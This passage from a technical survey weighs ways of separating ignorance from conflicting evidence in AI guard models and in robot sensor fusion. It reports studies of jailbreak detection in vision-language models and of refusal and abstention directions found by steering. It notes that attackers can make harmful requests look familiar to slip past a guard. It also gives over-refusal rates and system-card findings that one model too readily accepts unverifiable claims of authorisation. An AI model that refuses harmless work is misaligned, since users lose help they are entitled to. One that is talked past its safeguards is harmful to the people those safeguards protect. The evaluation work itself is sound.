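| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Density of training examples (DDU) | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |

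So a second channel can beat a well-tuned single score, but the networks trained to report evidence did not. The evidential network scored below the ordinary one in every column, though by only one or two points on CIFAR-10. The posterior network, whose evidence is the closest to a count of precedents, did much worse on ImageNet, possibly because condensing each photograph to 16 numbers discarded whatever made it unfamiliar. A successor, the natural posterior network, scored 0.256 and 0.220 on CIFAR-10, so it usually gave higher ignorance scores to familiar images than to unfamiliar ones. Hofman and colleagues mostly used each method's published settings and did not include the information bottleneck or the repairs from 2024 to 2026, some of which may do better.

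The credal wrapper beat temperature scaling by 1 to 4 points. Temperature scaling can change the order of inputs by confidence when there are many labels but not when there are two, so its own gain wouldn't transfer to a guard with two labels.

These differences are modest in practice. Suppose 10,000 of a service's million daily requests are unfamiliar, and the operator accepts flagging 5% of the familiar ones. If the uncertainty scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a method with an AUROC of 0.828 would catch about 38% of the unfamiliar requests, compared with about 29% at 0.779 and 24% at 0.743. Even the best of the three would flag about 49,500 familiar requests along with 3,800 unfamiliar ones. The credal wrapper, at its best AUROC of 0.952, would catch about 76% of the unfamiliar requests.

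Distance methods vary widely in performance. The density method DDU beat the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 but did much worse than it on near images from ImageNet. In Ray's comparison, the distance to the nearest training examples had an average AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.883 for the ensemble and 0.679 for a distance that assumes bell-shaped clusters. Ray's own method combined distances with the classifier's probabilities and reached 0.948, but its last stage had trained on examples of two of the three types of unfamiliar image in the test.

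Ensembles also need more computing, roughly ten times as much for ten copies of a guard with 8 billion parameters as for one. A version that needs less computing shares one network and trains only ten final layers. On CIFAR-10, disagreement among its members detected unfamiliar images no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.502 for near images and 0.498 for far ones. The ten final layers all receive the same representation, so if that representation makes a strange input look ordinary, nothing in it will cause them to disagree.

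### Ranking, mistakes and learning

A method can rank inputs well and still give a misleading range. Hofman and colleagues tested whether credal sets contained the true spread of opinion about each image, using collections labelled by many people so that this spread was roughly known. On microscope pictures of mouse bone, the sets from three credal methods contained it for only 2% to 4% of images. On a small collection of medical scans, one method succeeded for 83% of images, with very wide sets, and the other two for about a quarter. An operator could use the width of such a range to choose requests for review, but shouldn't assume that the true harm rate lies inside it.

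A separate measure of ignorance mattered less for catching mistakes than for detecting unfamiliar images. Hofman and colleagues rejected the most uncertain images first and measured average accuracy on the rest. On ImageNet, the ordinary network scored 0.927, the ensemble 0.935 and the evidential network 0.907.

Hofman and colleagues also tested whether ignorance is a good guide to which examples to label next. A guard operator makes a similar choice when deciding which requests to send to reviewers to improve the guard. In theory, labels are most useful where ignorance is greatest. On one artificial data set with five labels, a single network's average accuracy during training was 0.875 when it chose examples at random and 0.890 when it chose those closest to the boundary between two labels. An ensemble reached 0.783 when it chose by disagreement and 0.857 when it chose by total uncertainty.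 On CIFAR-10, the ensemble reached 0.843 with either method and beat the single network's 0.815, mostly because an ensemble is a better classifier. These results weaken the argument that an operator needs ignorance as a separate quantity to decide what to review, although, as Hofman and colleagues allow, disagreement may be a poor estimate of ignorance here.

Neither Hofman and colleagues nor Ray tested text, and McNamara tested multiple-choice questions. None of them trained a guard model, so their results don't show which method would work best on unfamiliar harmful requests. The comparisons also didn't include attackers, who can try to make a harmful request look familiar if they know that a guard reviews unfamiliar input.

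### Ignorance and conflict in vision-language models

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, came closer to safety. They studied models that answer questions about pictures, and computed ignorance and conflict separately without any retraining. Their method reads the model's last layer, which turns a list of internal features into scores for possible next words. Each feature either supports or opposes each output. The method adds up the supporting evidence $e_j^+$ and the opposing evidence $e_j^-$ for output $j$, and converts an amount of evidence $e$ into a Dempster-Shafer mass of $1 - \exp(-e)$. Combining the masses with Dempster's rule gives

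$$\text{conflict} = \sum_j \eta_j^+ \eta_j^-, \qquad \text{ignorance} = \sum_j \exp(-e_j^-)$$

where $\eta_j^+$ and $\eta_j^-$ are the shares of support and opposition for output $j$. Conflict is high when the same output has strong support and strong opposition. Ignorance is high when there is little evidence against the outputs. An output with no opposing evidence contributes 1, and one with 3 units contributes 0.05. Supporting evidence doesn't enter the formula for ignorance, so this is a narrower quantity than the uncommitted mass in a two-channel classifier. The evidence also concerns which word comes next rather than whether the request is harmful.

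Huang and colleagues averaged both numbers over each answer and tested whether wrong or harmful answers scored higher than acceptable ones. They tested four models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, on four sources of failure. To test for hallucination, they asked about objects or relationships that weren't in the picture. The adversarial images had small changes designed to mislead the model, and the unfamiliar inputs were blurred, noisy or in the style of a painting. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models.

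| Source of failure | Conflict | Ignorance | Best of five rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.742 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.752 |
| Adversarial images | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.717 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.694 |

On average, ignorance was a better signal than conflict for failures on unfamiliar inputs, while conflict was better for hallucinations, as the theory suggests. On unfamiliar inputs, ignorance beat the competing methods by 25 points and conflict beat them by 20. On hallucinations and jailbreaks, conflict led by 2 points or less, and ignorance was behind. Results also varied widely between models. For hallucinations in InternVL2.5, ignorance scored 0.768 and conflict 0.611, the reverse of the general pattern.

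Measuring conflict adds about a thousandth of a second and measuring ignorance about five thousandths, while methods that generate ten answers and compare them take nearly a second. In a side experiment with small image classifiers, Huang and colleagues compared their ignorance measure with trained alternatives. Their measure detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.995 on both data sets, compared with 0.985 and 0.969 for an ensemble and 0.802 on both for an evidential network.

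Of the 2,800 items in the jailbreak test, 1,800 were pictures with a false label written on them, and the model had to choose between the true label and the false one. Choosing the false label is a mistake but not a harmful answer. The other 1,000 were real, open-ended attempts to get harmful content, using text drawn in the picture, altered pixels or both. On these attempts alone, the average AUROC was a respectable 0.80 for conflict and 0.77 for ignorance.

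However, the signal can fail when the two types are pooled. On Qwen2.5-VL, conflict scored 0.920 on the open-ended attempts and 0.997 on the structured questions, but only 0.535 on the whole jailbreak set. This is probably because the typical level of conflict differs between the two types, so a harmful answer of one type can score lower than an acceptable answer of the other. The failure matters because a guard would have to use one threshold for a mixture of requests.

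The advantage also mostly disappeared in a larger model. On a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, the results were:

| Source of failure | Conflict | Ignorance | Best of five rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.817 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.640 | 0.659 | 0.854 |
| Adversarial images | 0.759 | 0.665 | 0.823 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 0.731 | 0.714 | 0.717 |

Huang and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with those of the smaller models, but ignorance no longer scored highest on unfamiliar inputs. Averaged over all four sources, conflict scored 0.737 and the best competing method 0.728. Combining conflict and ignorance still helped slightly. For hallucinations, flagging an answer when either was high gave an F1 score of 0.923, compared with 0.907 for conflict alone and 0.914 for ignorance alone.

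HiddenDetect, the competing method that did best on jailbreaks, checks for internal signs that the model is about to refuse. Its lead of about 20 points makes sense because a model may have ample evidence, with little conflict, about which words answer a harmful question. In that case, neither signal would give any warning.

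## Refusing and not knowing inside language models

A chatbot can also decline a request without a separate guard model. Its safety refusals can sound much like its abstentions due to lack of knowledge, so researchers look inside the model to see whether it represents harm and ignorance separately.

### Finding a direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. To find out how a property shows up in these numbers, researchers collect a set $P$ of prompts that have the property and a set $Q$ that lack it. They average the activations $h$ over each set, usually at the last token of the prompt, and subtract:

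$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q} h(x)$$

Subtracting a model's activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful prompts gives a safety-refusal direction in activation space. Subtracting its activations on answerable questions from those on unanswerable questions gives an abstention direction. In steering, researchers add one of these directions to the activations while the model writes, to see whether its behaviour changes.

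Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for perpendicular ones. In a model with 2,560 activations per token, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.1 is a sign that two directions are related.

The subtraction picks up every difference between the two sets, including unintended ones such as topic or length. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) reduced this problem by writing pairs from one template, such as the same question about a real novel and an invented one. The resulting directions affected behaviour more than directions from unrelated datasets did.

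### Abstention and safety refusal

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models using three kinds of unanswerable question: questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, maths problems with no solution, and questions with a false premise. Each kind gave its own direction, and the three directions were partly aligned, with cosines of 0.24 to 0.57. The researchers then calculated the single direction that best fits all three. It accounted for 55% to 67% of their combined squared length, compared with 33% if the three had been perpendicular.

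Adding this shared direction made the models abstain on 78% to 100% of questions they would otherwise have answered, while adding a random direction made them abstain on at most 13%. The shared direction also worked on trivia questions that were not used to find it. Qwen often expressed doubt and then answered anyway.

The wording of the replies depended on the direction. With the abstention direction, 87% to 96% of valid replies cited things like missing information or a false premise. With the safety-refusal direction, at least 96% cited safety. One test question was who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. Llama's reply was that there was no record of any such person with the abstention direction, and that it couldn't provide that information with the safety-refusal direction.

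The cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 across the three models, so they overlap only in part. Other studies disagree about how much. *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026) found them almost perpendicular, while *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a large overlap.

| Study | Reason for abstaining | Models | Cosine with safety refusal |
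|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Missing knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 on average over layers, 0.18 at most |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguous question | Qwen3-4B | 0.09 |
| Itai and colleagues | Missing knowledge | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues | Shared by three kinds | One each of Llama, Qwen and Gemma | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Son and colleagues | Missing knowledge | Two each of Llama, Qwen and Gemma | 0.70 to 0.79 |

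Different models can't be the whole explanation, because Aaliyan tested Llama-3.1-8B and so did Lim and colleagues. The choice of prompts probably matters more. Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist and another for that of a real private person, while the other two were versions of these that the model could properly answer. The researchers kept only the sets in which all six models declined the first two prompts and answered the others, and they reported the layer where the directions agreed most. Both choices favour a high cosine. They also report that the projection of each direction onto a common one is 0.92 to 0.95, but that follows from the cosines, and even two perpendicular directions would give 0.71.

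Their more informative test used simple classifiers that read the activations. A classifier trained only to tell harmful requests from their harmless versions also told unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on answerability was only 58% to 63% accurate at detecting harmful requests. A monitor that reads a model's safety-refusal signal may therefore also react to missing knowledge, and an operator who treated every alarm as evidence of harm would then mistake missing knowledge for harm. The first classifier may simply have learned to recognise that the model was about to decline.

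Son and colleagues found that the signals distinguishing the two reasons for declining became clear only in the last layers. They suggest that a model first commits to declining and then specifies why. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that the directions for different types of refusal mostly affect how a model declines, with less influence on whether it does.

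Distinct directions can also interact, and *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this can happen even when they are perpendicular. Lim and colleagues found that abstention and safety refusal interact, so changing one can weaken the other.

A larger difference from request B is that, in all of these experiments, the model lacks the answer to a question or the question has none. With request B, the model may have the information it needs to answer but no basis for judging whether answering would be harmful. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compare requests whose harmfulness is clear with requests whose harmfulness the model has no basis for judging.

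### Harmfulness and refusal

A model can also represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting markers that follow the instruction. When the model refused a harmless request, the activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the end of the instruction, but those for other refused requests at the end of the prompt.

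To check that these were two separate signals, the researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless prompt, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No", although the same direction makes a model refuse ordinary requests.

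Zhao et al. found that activations at the last token of the prompt mainly represent the decision to refuse. Lim et al., Son et al. and Itai et al. all took activations from that token, so the safety-refusal directions they compared with abstention may represent the decision to refuse more than harm.

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector, Latent Guard, and tested it on persuasive harmful prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. *HARC* (2026) instead trains models to link the harmfulness and refusal signals more closely.

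But the signal doesn't measure how unfamiliar a request is. Zhao and colleagues measured how much closer a request was to the average harmful request than to the average harmless one. A request at distances of 10 and 12 from the two averages gets the same score as one at 100 and 102, although the second is far from everything familiar. The subtraction discards the overall distance, just as a guard model's final step discards the overall size of its raw scores. An operator could keep both distances and review requests that are far from both averages, although distance methods had mixed results on images.

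### Present but not used

Information in a model's activations doesn't necessarily affect what the model does. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave 11 models matched pairs of possible and impossible problems in maths and programming. The cotangent of −540°, for example, is undefined, but a model may answer that it is 0. Before the models had written anything, a single direction in their activations separated the impossible problems from the possible ones with an average AUROC of 0.939. The models still often answered the impossible problems. In samples of 50 impossible problems per model and subject, they almost never said outright that they couldn't answer.

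A model can have a signal that a question has no answer without acting on it. Du and Hu think this signal isn't connected to the mechanism for refusing. The signal's average cosine similarity with the safety-refusal direction was only 0.087, and it was already present before the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Steering is stronger evidence than reading activations because it shows that changing a signal can change the output. In Mistral-7B, steering along Du and Hu's direction changed whether the model treated a problem as invalid 33 to 44 percentage points more often than steering along a random direction did. The effect was weaker or one-sided in several other models. The two kinds of evidence can also disagree sharply. In Aaliyan's results, a simple classifier identified with perfect accuracy which prompts called for abstention, yet removing the abstention direction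 had little effect on behaviour.

Even successful steering doesn't show that a model normally uses a signal to decide. Steering may push the activations further than any real prompt would. It can also make a model respond as if it didn't know something it does know. When steered, Llama denied that anyone had children with both Caesar and Antony, though it would otherwise have answered the question. Lim and colleagues leave open whether their direction represents abstention specifically or a general tendency to withhold answers. To show that a model uses ignorance in its decisions, researchers would have to show that the signal rises on naturally unfamiliar requests, that it predicts how the model handles them, and that changing it alone changes the outcome.

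### Refusing harmless requests

Another way to look for ignorance treated as harm is to study how models behave. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) defines over-refusal as declining a safe request because it seems to resemble a harmful one, for example declining to translate a text with sensitive phrasing.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured it in 21 models whose weights anyone can download. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful:

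| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the rate of giving unsafe answers (−0.03). If over-refusal were simply a side effect of caution, the models that refused more harmless prompts should have given fewer unsafe answers.

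Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main cause either. On another benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish. These subjects are not obscure, so a more likely explanation is that the training data contained many attacks on certain groups and the models learned to treat the groups' names as a warning sign. Al Hasan and Biswas likewise think that over-refusing models react to surface signs of risk. In two-channel terms, such a model has too much evidence of harm, and that evidence is misleading.

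However, these benchmarks can't rule out that models also treat ignorance as harm, because their prompts resemble harmful ones. A harmless request in an unfamiliar notation would be a better test. The scoring also doesn't record why a model refused. Al Hasan and Biswas sorted replies into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers, so "I can't tell what you mean" would probably have counted as a refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology research prompts, counts even an empty reply as a refusal.

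Over-refusal is now rare in some leading models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, the model refused none of the harmless prompts on sensitive topics when tested without special instructions, and 0.34% with the instructions it has on claude.ai. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% and 1.54%, respectively.

Those tests did not include the separate classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside Fable 5.1. In cybersecurity, Anthropic expects these classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests because it chose a wide safety margin while it works to make them more reliable. This comes closer to treating uncertainty as harm, but the uncertainty is Anthropic's, about how well its classifiers work, and the margin applies to all of cybersecurity rather than just the requests that a classifier has least basis to judge.

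### Judging the answer instead of the intent

A developer can also make the decision depend less on knowing what the user wants. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that judges whether the model's answer is safe, whereas older methods taught the model to judge whether the request was malicious. The model first learns to reason about the written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful answers and penalizes unsafe ones in proportion to how serious the harm would be. It also rewards indirect help, such as explaining a subject in general terms or suggesting a safer alternative.

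A partial answer can be the best choice over a wide range of beliefs about the user. Suppose, as before, that helping with a harmful request has a loss of 20 and refusing a harmless one has a loss of 5. Suppose also that a general answer, without the dangerous details, has a loss of 1 if the request is harmless and 2 if it is harmful. If the probability of harm is $p$, the expected loss of the general answer is $1 + p$. This is lower than the expected loss of a full answer when $p$ is above about 5%, and lower than that of refusing when $p$ is below about 67%. The model therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of intent, and it matters less whether an intermediate score comes from ignorance or from conflicting evidence.

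OpenAI reports that GPT-5, which had this training, was safer than its earlier model o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and that its remaining failures were less severe. It was also substantially more helpful. Comparing two released products can't isolate the effect of the training, but OpenAI reports similar benefits from controlled experiments.

The method still requires the model to know which details are dangerous. On an unfamiliar subject, it could include the crucial step in a partial answer without recognising it. Partial answers can also go too far on familiar subjects. In Anthropic's tests without special instructions, Fable 5.1 avoided helping with harmful requests 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for Claude Opus 5, and most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. The model often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details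 meant to reduce the risk. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative, and many of these answers discouraged drug use, so some may have done more good than harm.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. The model still refuses the same requests, but its refusals are made more constructive by adding explanations.

### Asking the user

When the intent behind a request is unclear, an assistant can ask about it before answering. Itai and colleagues give an example where the wording was ambiguous. When a user asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, Qwen3-4B confidently gave a wrong date. After the researchers added the direction for ambiguous questions, the model asked which bill the user meant. Across their tests, however, this kind of steering also made the model abstain on more questions that were clear.

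Much less evidence exists about questions that probe for harmful intent. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation than previous models did, for example by asking about it. Anthropic's reviewers later found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted. Neither finding shows how often asking a question leads to a better decision.

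Asking users for their purpose is less useful when they can easily lie. Suppose 5% of the users who send a certain ambiguous request mean harm, and every honest user can give a legitimate purpose. If 80% of the malicious users can invent one, a good explanation lowers the probability of harm only from 5% to 4%. If 10% can, the probability falls to about 0.5%. A question that requires knowledge an honest user would have is therefore more useful than just asking for a reason.

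An assistant that asks the user a question also has to judge how far to trust the answer. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. It also found that Fable 5.1 was slightly more willing than its predecessor to play an extremist when a request was presented as academic or historical. A model with these weaknesses could ask the right question and then trust the answer too much.

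## The record in sensor fusion

A robot's sonar, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produces many faulty readings, and sensor fusion combines them into a map the robot can steer by. Some engineers fuse the readings with ordinary probability, which represents each claim with one number, and others with Dempster-Shafer theory, which uses two. They have argued about the choice since the 1980s, long before anyone built a guard model, and they can often check a map against the room.

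### One cell, two readings

An occupancy grid divides the space around a robot into small cells, often 10 centimetres across, and stores an estimate of whether each cell is occupied. *Using Occupancy Grids for Mobile Robot Perception and Navigation* (Elfes, 1989) set out the Bayesian version. Every cell starts with a 0.5 probability of being occupied. If a sensor beam returns from 2 metres away, the probability rises for cells at that distance and falls for the cells in front of them. Cells behind the obstacle keep their value because the beam didn't reach them.

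Elfes labels a map cell occupied if its probability of occupancy is above 0.5, empty if it is below, and unknown if it is exactly 0.5 or, optionally, within some band around it. But contradictory readings can also bring a cell's probability back to 0.5, so "unknown" covers both ignorance and conflict.

An evidential grid gives each cell three Dempster-Shafer masses, for occupied, free and unknown, and starts with all the mass on unknown. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, give a sensor reading the same strength in evidential and Bayesian grids by setting the mass on occupied plus half the mass on unknown equal to the Bayesian probability of occupancy. A reading that would raise that probability from 0.5 to 0.88 then becomes a mass of 0.76 on occupied and 0.24 on unknown.

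Bayesian grids usually store the log-odds, $L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because updating is then just addition. Here the first reading adds 2, and an equally strong reading of "free" would then subtract 2.

| | Bayesian probability of "occupied" | Mass on occupied | Mass on free | Mass on unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the reading of "occupied" | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.24 |
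| After the reading of "free" | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

In the evidential grid, Dempster's rule removes the conflicting mass, 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58, and rescales the rest. The Bayesian cell returns to its starting value, while the evidential cell shows that the readings disagreed.

A Bayesian grid with a counter for the readings in each cell would do nearly as well as an evidential grid, since the count distinguishes a probability of 0.5 after two readings from 0.5 after none. Berlenko and Krinkin tried such a grid and found no benefit from the counter, but they scored only the probabilities, which the counter doesn't change. They say this grid stores two numbers per cell and the evidential grid stores three, but the three evidential masses add up to 1, so storing two of them is enough.

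### Detecting movement

Conflict can reveal that something has moved. Suppose a cell has had ten weak readings of "free", each subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds, and then a car drives into it. The evidential cell has a mass of 0.94 on free, so a strong reading of "occupied" produces a conflict of 0.72. The Bayesian probability that the cell is occupied rises only from 0.007 to 0.05, so the map still shows empty space. Berlenko and Krinkin credit Julien Moras and colleagues with using conflict this way in 2011 to detect moving objects in traffic. A Bayesian program could raise a similar alarm by comparing each new reading with the cell's probability before that reading.

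The unknown mass can't do this job, because it falls with every informative reading, whatever the reading says. If a cell has masses $o_1$, $f_1$ and $u_1$ for occupied, free and unknown, and a reading has $o_2$, $f_2$ and $u_2$, the new unknown mass is

$$u = \frac{u_1 u_2}{1-K}, \qquad K = o_1 f_2 + f_1 o_2$$

As long as the cell still has some unknown mass, $o_1$ and $f_1$ are both less than 1, so $K$ is less than $f_2 + o_2$, which equals $1 - u_2$. Then $u_2$ is less than $1-K$, so $u$ is less than $u_1$, and a car driving through the cell makes it look better known.

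Conflict has other causes too. Berlenko and Krinkin split real scans of an office and a university building between two virtual robots and merged the resulting maps. They found conflict in 35% and 13% of the cells at the edges of obstacles, and the conflict exceeded 0.9 in about a tenth of those. Passing people may explain some of the conflict, but small errors about where a wall ends would have the same effect.

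### Bayesian against Dempster-Shafer

Pagac, Nebot and Durrant-Whyte (1998), in *An evidential approach to map-building for autonomous vehicles*, used Dempster's rule to build maps from sonar readings in real environments. They valued the method because it lets engineers analyse the quality of the data, an advantage separate from map accuracy.

A trial on a real robot favoured Dempster-Shafer theory, though not decisively. Ivanjko, Petrović and Brezak (2009), in *Experimental Comparison of Sonar Based Occupancy Grid Mapping Methods*, drove a robot along a 27-metre corridor and compared six main kinds of sonar map. Judging by eye, they ranked the Dempster-Shafer map in the top two and found the Bayesian map poor around door niches. The Dempster-Shafer map got worse at the ends of the corridor, where many readings were false. The other good method, MURIEL, did better there. It discards any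 reading that repeats the angle and distance of an earlier one, so that the same evidence doesn't count twice.

But the same readings affected the two grids in that trial differently. The strongest possible reading of "free" took an unobserved cell's occupancy probability to 0.30 in the Bayesian grid and to 0.375 in the evidential grid, with the latter's unknown mass split equally. The difference in quality could have come from these settings instead of the rule for combining readings.

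Berlenko and Krinkin show how much such settings can matter. When they chose the settings for each method separately, Dempster-Shafer maps of a simulated room had boundaries 12% sharper than Bayesian maps. After they matched the strength of individual readings, the Dempster-Shafer boundaries were 22% less sharp. With matched readings, the Bayesian grid also classified more cells correctly in every setting:

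| Test | Bayesian | Dempster-Shafer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated building, one robot | 99.25% | 99.12% |
| Simulated room, three robots | 98.48% | 97.43% |
| Real scans, Intel Research Lab | 89.71% | 87.29% |
| Real scans, Freiburg university building | 95.99% | 95.12% |

The figures for the real buildings cover slightly different cells for each method. On the cells that both had mapped, the Bayesian method led by 1.8 points at Intel and 0.7 at Freiburg. These differences hardly affected navigation. A route planner tested on 500 journeys with the simulated maps found a route on both maps for 499 of them, and 76% of the routes were identical.

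Berlenko and Krinkin attribute the Bayesian lead mainly to how Dempster's rule removes conflict. That can't be the whole explanation, because a gap also appears when the readings agree. After three readings of "occupied", each giving a probability of 0.88 alone, the Bayesian probability is 0.998 and the Dempster-Shafer one is 0.993. This gap arises because the translation between masses and probabilities splits the unknown mass equally, which makes each reading count slightly less once it combines with others.

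The result reversed when Berlenko and Krinkin matched the readings by plausibility instead, which puts 0.86 of the mass on "occupied" for the same reading rather than 0.76. In the one-robot simulation, the Dempster-Shafer maps then had sharper boundaries and smaller squared errors than the Bayesian maps in all 15 runs, while accuracy was tied. In their conclusion, Berlenko and Krinkin attribute the smaller squared errors to the Bayesian maps, but their sign convention and abstract support attributing them to the Dempster-Shafer maps. Dempster's rule multiplies the plausibilities of "occupied" and "free" just as Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods, so using plausibility both to set the masses and to calculate the final probability would always give exactly the Bayesian answer.

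Yager's rule, which turns conflict into unknown mass, didn't help either. It made boundaries 24% to 31% less sharp than Dempster's rule did. However, all of these trials measured only a single probability per cell. In the real buildings, they also covered only the 13% to 14% of cells with enough observations to establish the truth, which left out the unexplored edges of the map, where the unknown mass is largest. The trials are good evidence that representing ignorance separately doesn't improve the probability, but they didn't test whether the measure of ignorance is itself useful, for example to tell a robot where to slow down.

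Identifying aircraft is closer to classifying text, because there are more than two labels and the evidence may favour a group of them. One sensor might recognise an exact model of aircraft, while another can tell only that it is a fighter. Bayesian methods can combine reports at different levels of detail, as Buede (1988) argued in *Shafer-Dempster and Bayesian reasoning* against a claim that they could not. A Bayesian can give every model of fighter the same likelihood of producing the report "fighter", so the report makes fighters more probable without favouring any one fighter model over another. The Bayesian still needs prior probabilities for the models, while a mass function can leave the choice between them open.

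Buede and Girardi (1997), in *A target identification comparison of Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer multisensor fusion*, later tested both methods on a wide range of aircraft scenarios. Some reports were missing, and others belonged to a different aircraft. Probability handled all of these problems and approached its long-run answer "much faster" than Dempster-Shafer theory. VisionBib's *ATR*, a bibliography, lists a 2000 correction to the paper, so the result deserves a little caution, but one would expect Dempster-Shafer theory to converge more slowly if each report leaves some mass uncommitted.

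### What people use

The number of papers about a method is a poor measure of how widely it is used. Berlenko and Krinkin name three widely used open-source mapping programs, GMapping, Google Cartographer and SLAM Toolbox, and all three use Bayesian grids by default. The Bayesian update takes a single addition per cell. In the textbook *Introduction to AI Robotics*, Murphy (2000) calls it the most popular method of its kind and says that Dempster-Shafer theory gives similar results.

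Descriptions of military work also lean towards Bayesian methods. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, by Bodenmüller of Airbus Defence and Space, applies them to naval and ground command systems, where a wrong identification can lead forces to fire on their own side or on civilians. In *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense*, Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues use Bayesian networks to help an interceptor distinguish the true target from other objects. Because a full network may be too slow, they run several small ones in parallel. They note that others had proposed Dempster-Shafer algorithms. Their paper describes research towards an operational system and does not report how one performed.

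Researchers in automated driving are actively studying evidential grids. *Adaptive Patched Grid Mapping* (2023) uses Dempster-Shafer theory for vehicle maps, and *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping* (2020), by Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein, combines the theory with a neural network. Two of those three researchers were at Ford, but neither paper is evidence that cars on sale use the method.

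### An "unknown" label in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and its software then changed her label several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other", the label for objects it couldn't identify.

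The software predicted that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was, and it ignored such an object unless it was already in the car's path. Each time the label changed, the software predicted the object's path without using its earlier movement. It detected the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any hard braking, to prevent false alarms from stopping the car. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. The safety board said the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety practices.

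The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour for most of that time. At that speed, braking hard at 7 metres per second squared would stop it in about 28 metres, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.4 seconds. The car could have slowed down in time if its software had treated an unidentified object near the road as something that might move. Even if it had braked that hard only 1.2 seconds before the impact, the collision speed would have been under 20 miles an hour.

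A better record of ignorance would not have been enough. An evidential system could have assigned its belief mass to "vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian", which would have been specific enough, because any of these can cross a road. But the car would have behaved the same way if the system had still assumed that unidentified objects stay put. A system with no "unknown" label would have been safer if it had assumed that anything beside the road might move into it.

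Developers of guard models can make the same mistake, as Ghosh and colleagues did when they counted the label "Needs Caution" as safe. A guard that assesses each message in a conversation without using the earlier ones also resembles software that discards an object's path whenever the object's label changes.

### Confidence in a safety argument

Developers of an automated vehicle justify putting it on the road with a safety argument, which is a set of claims with the evidence for each. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) attach a subjective logic opinion to each claim and update it as the vehicle drives.

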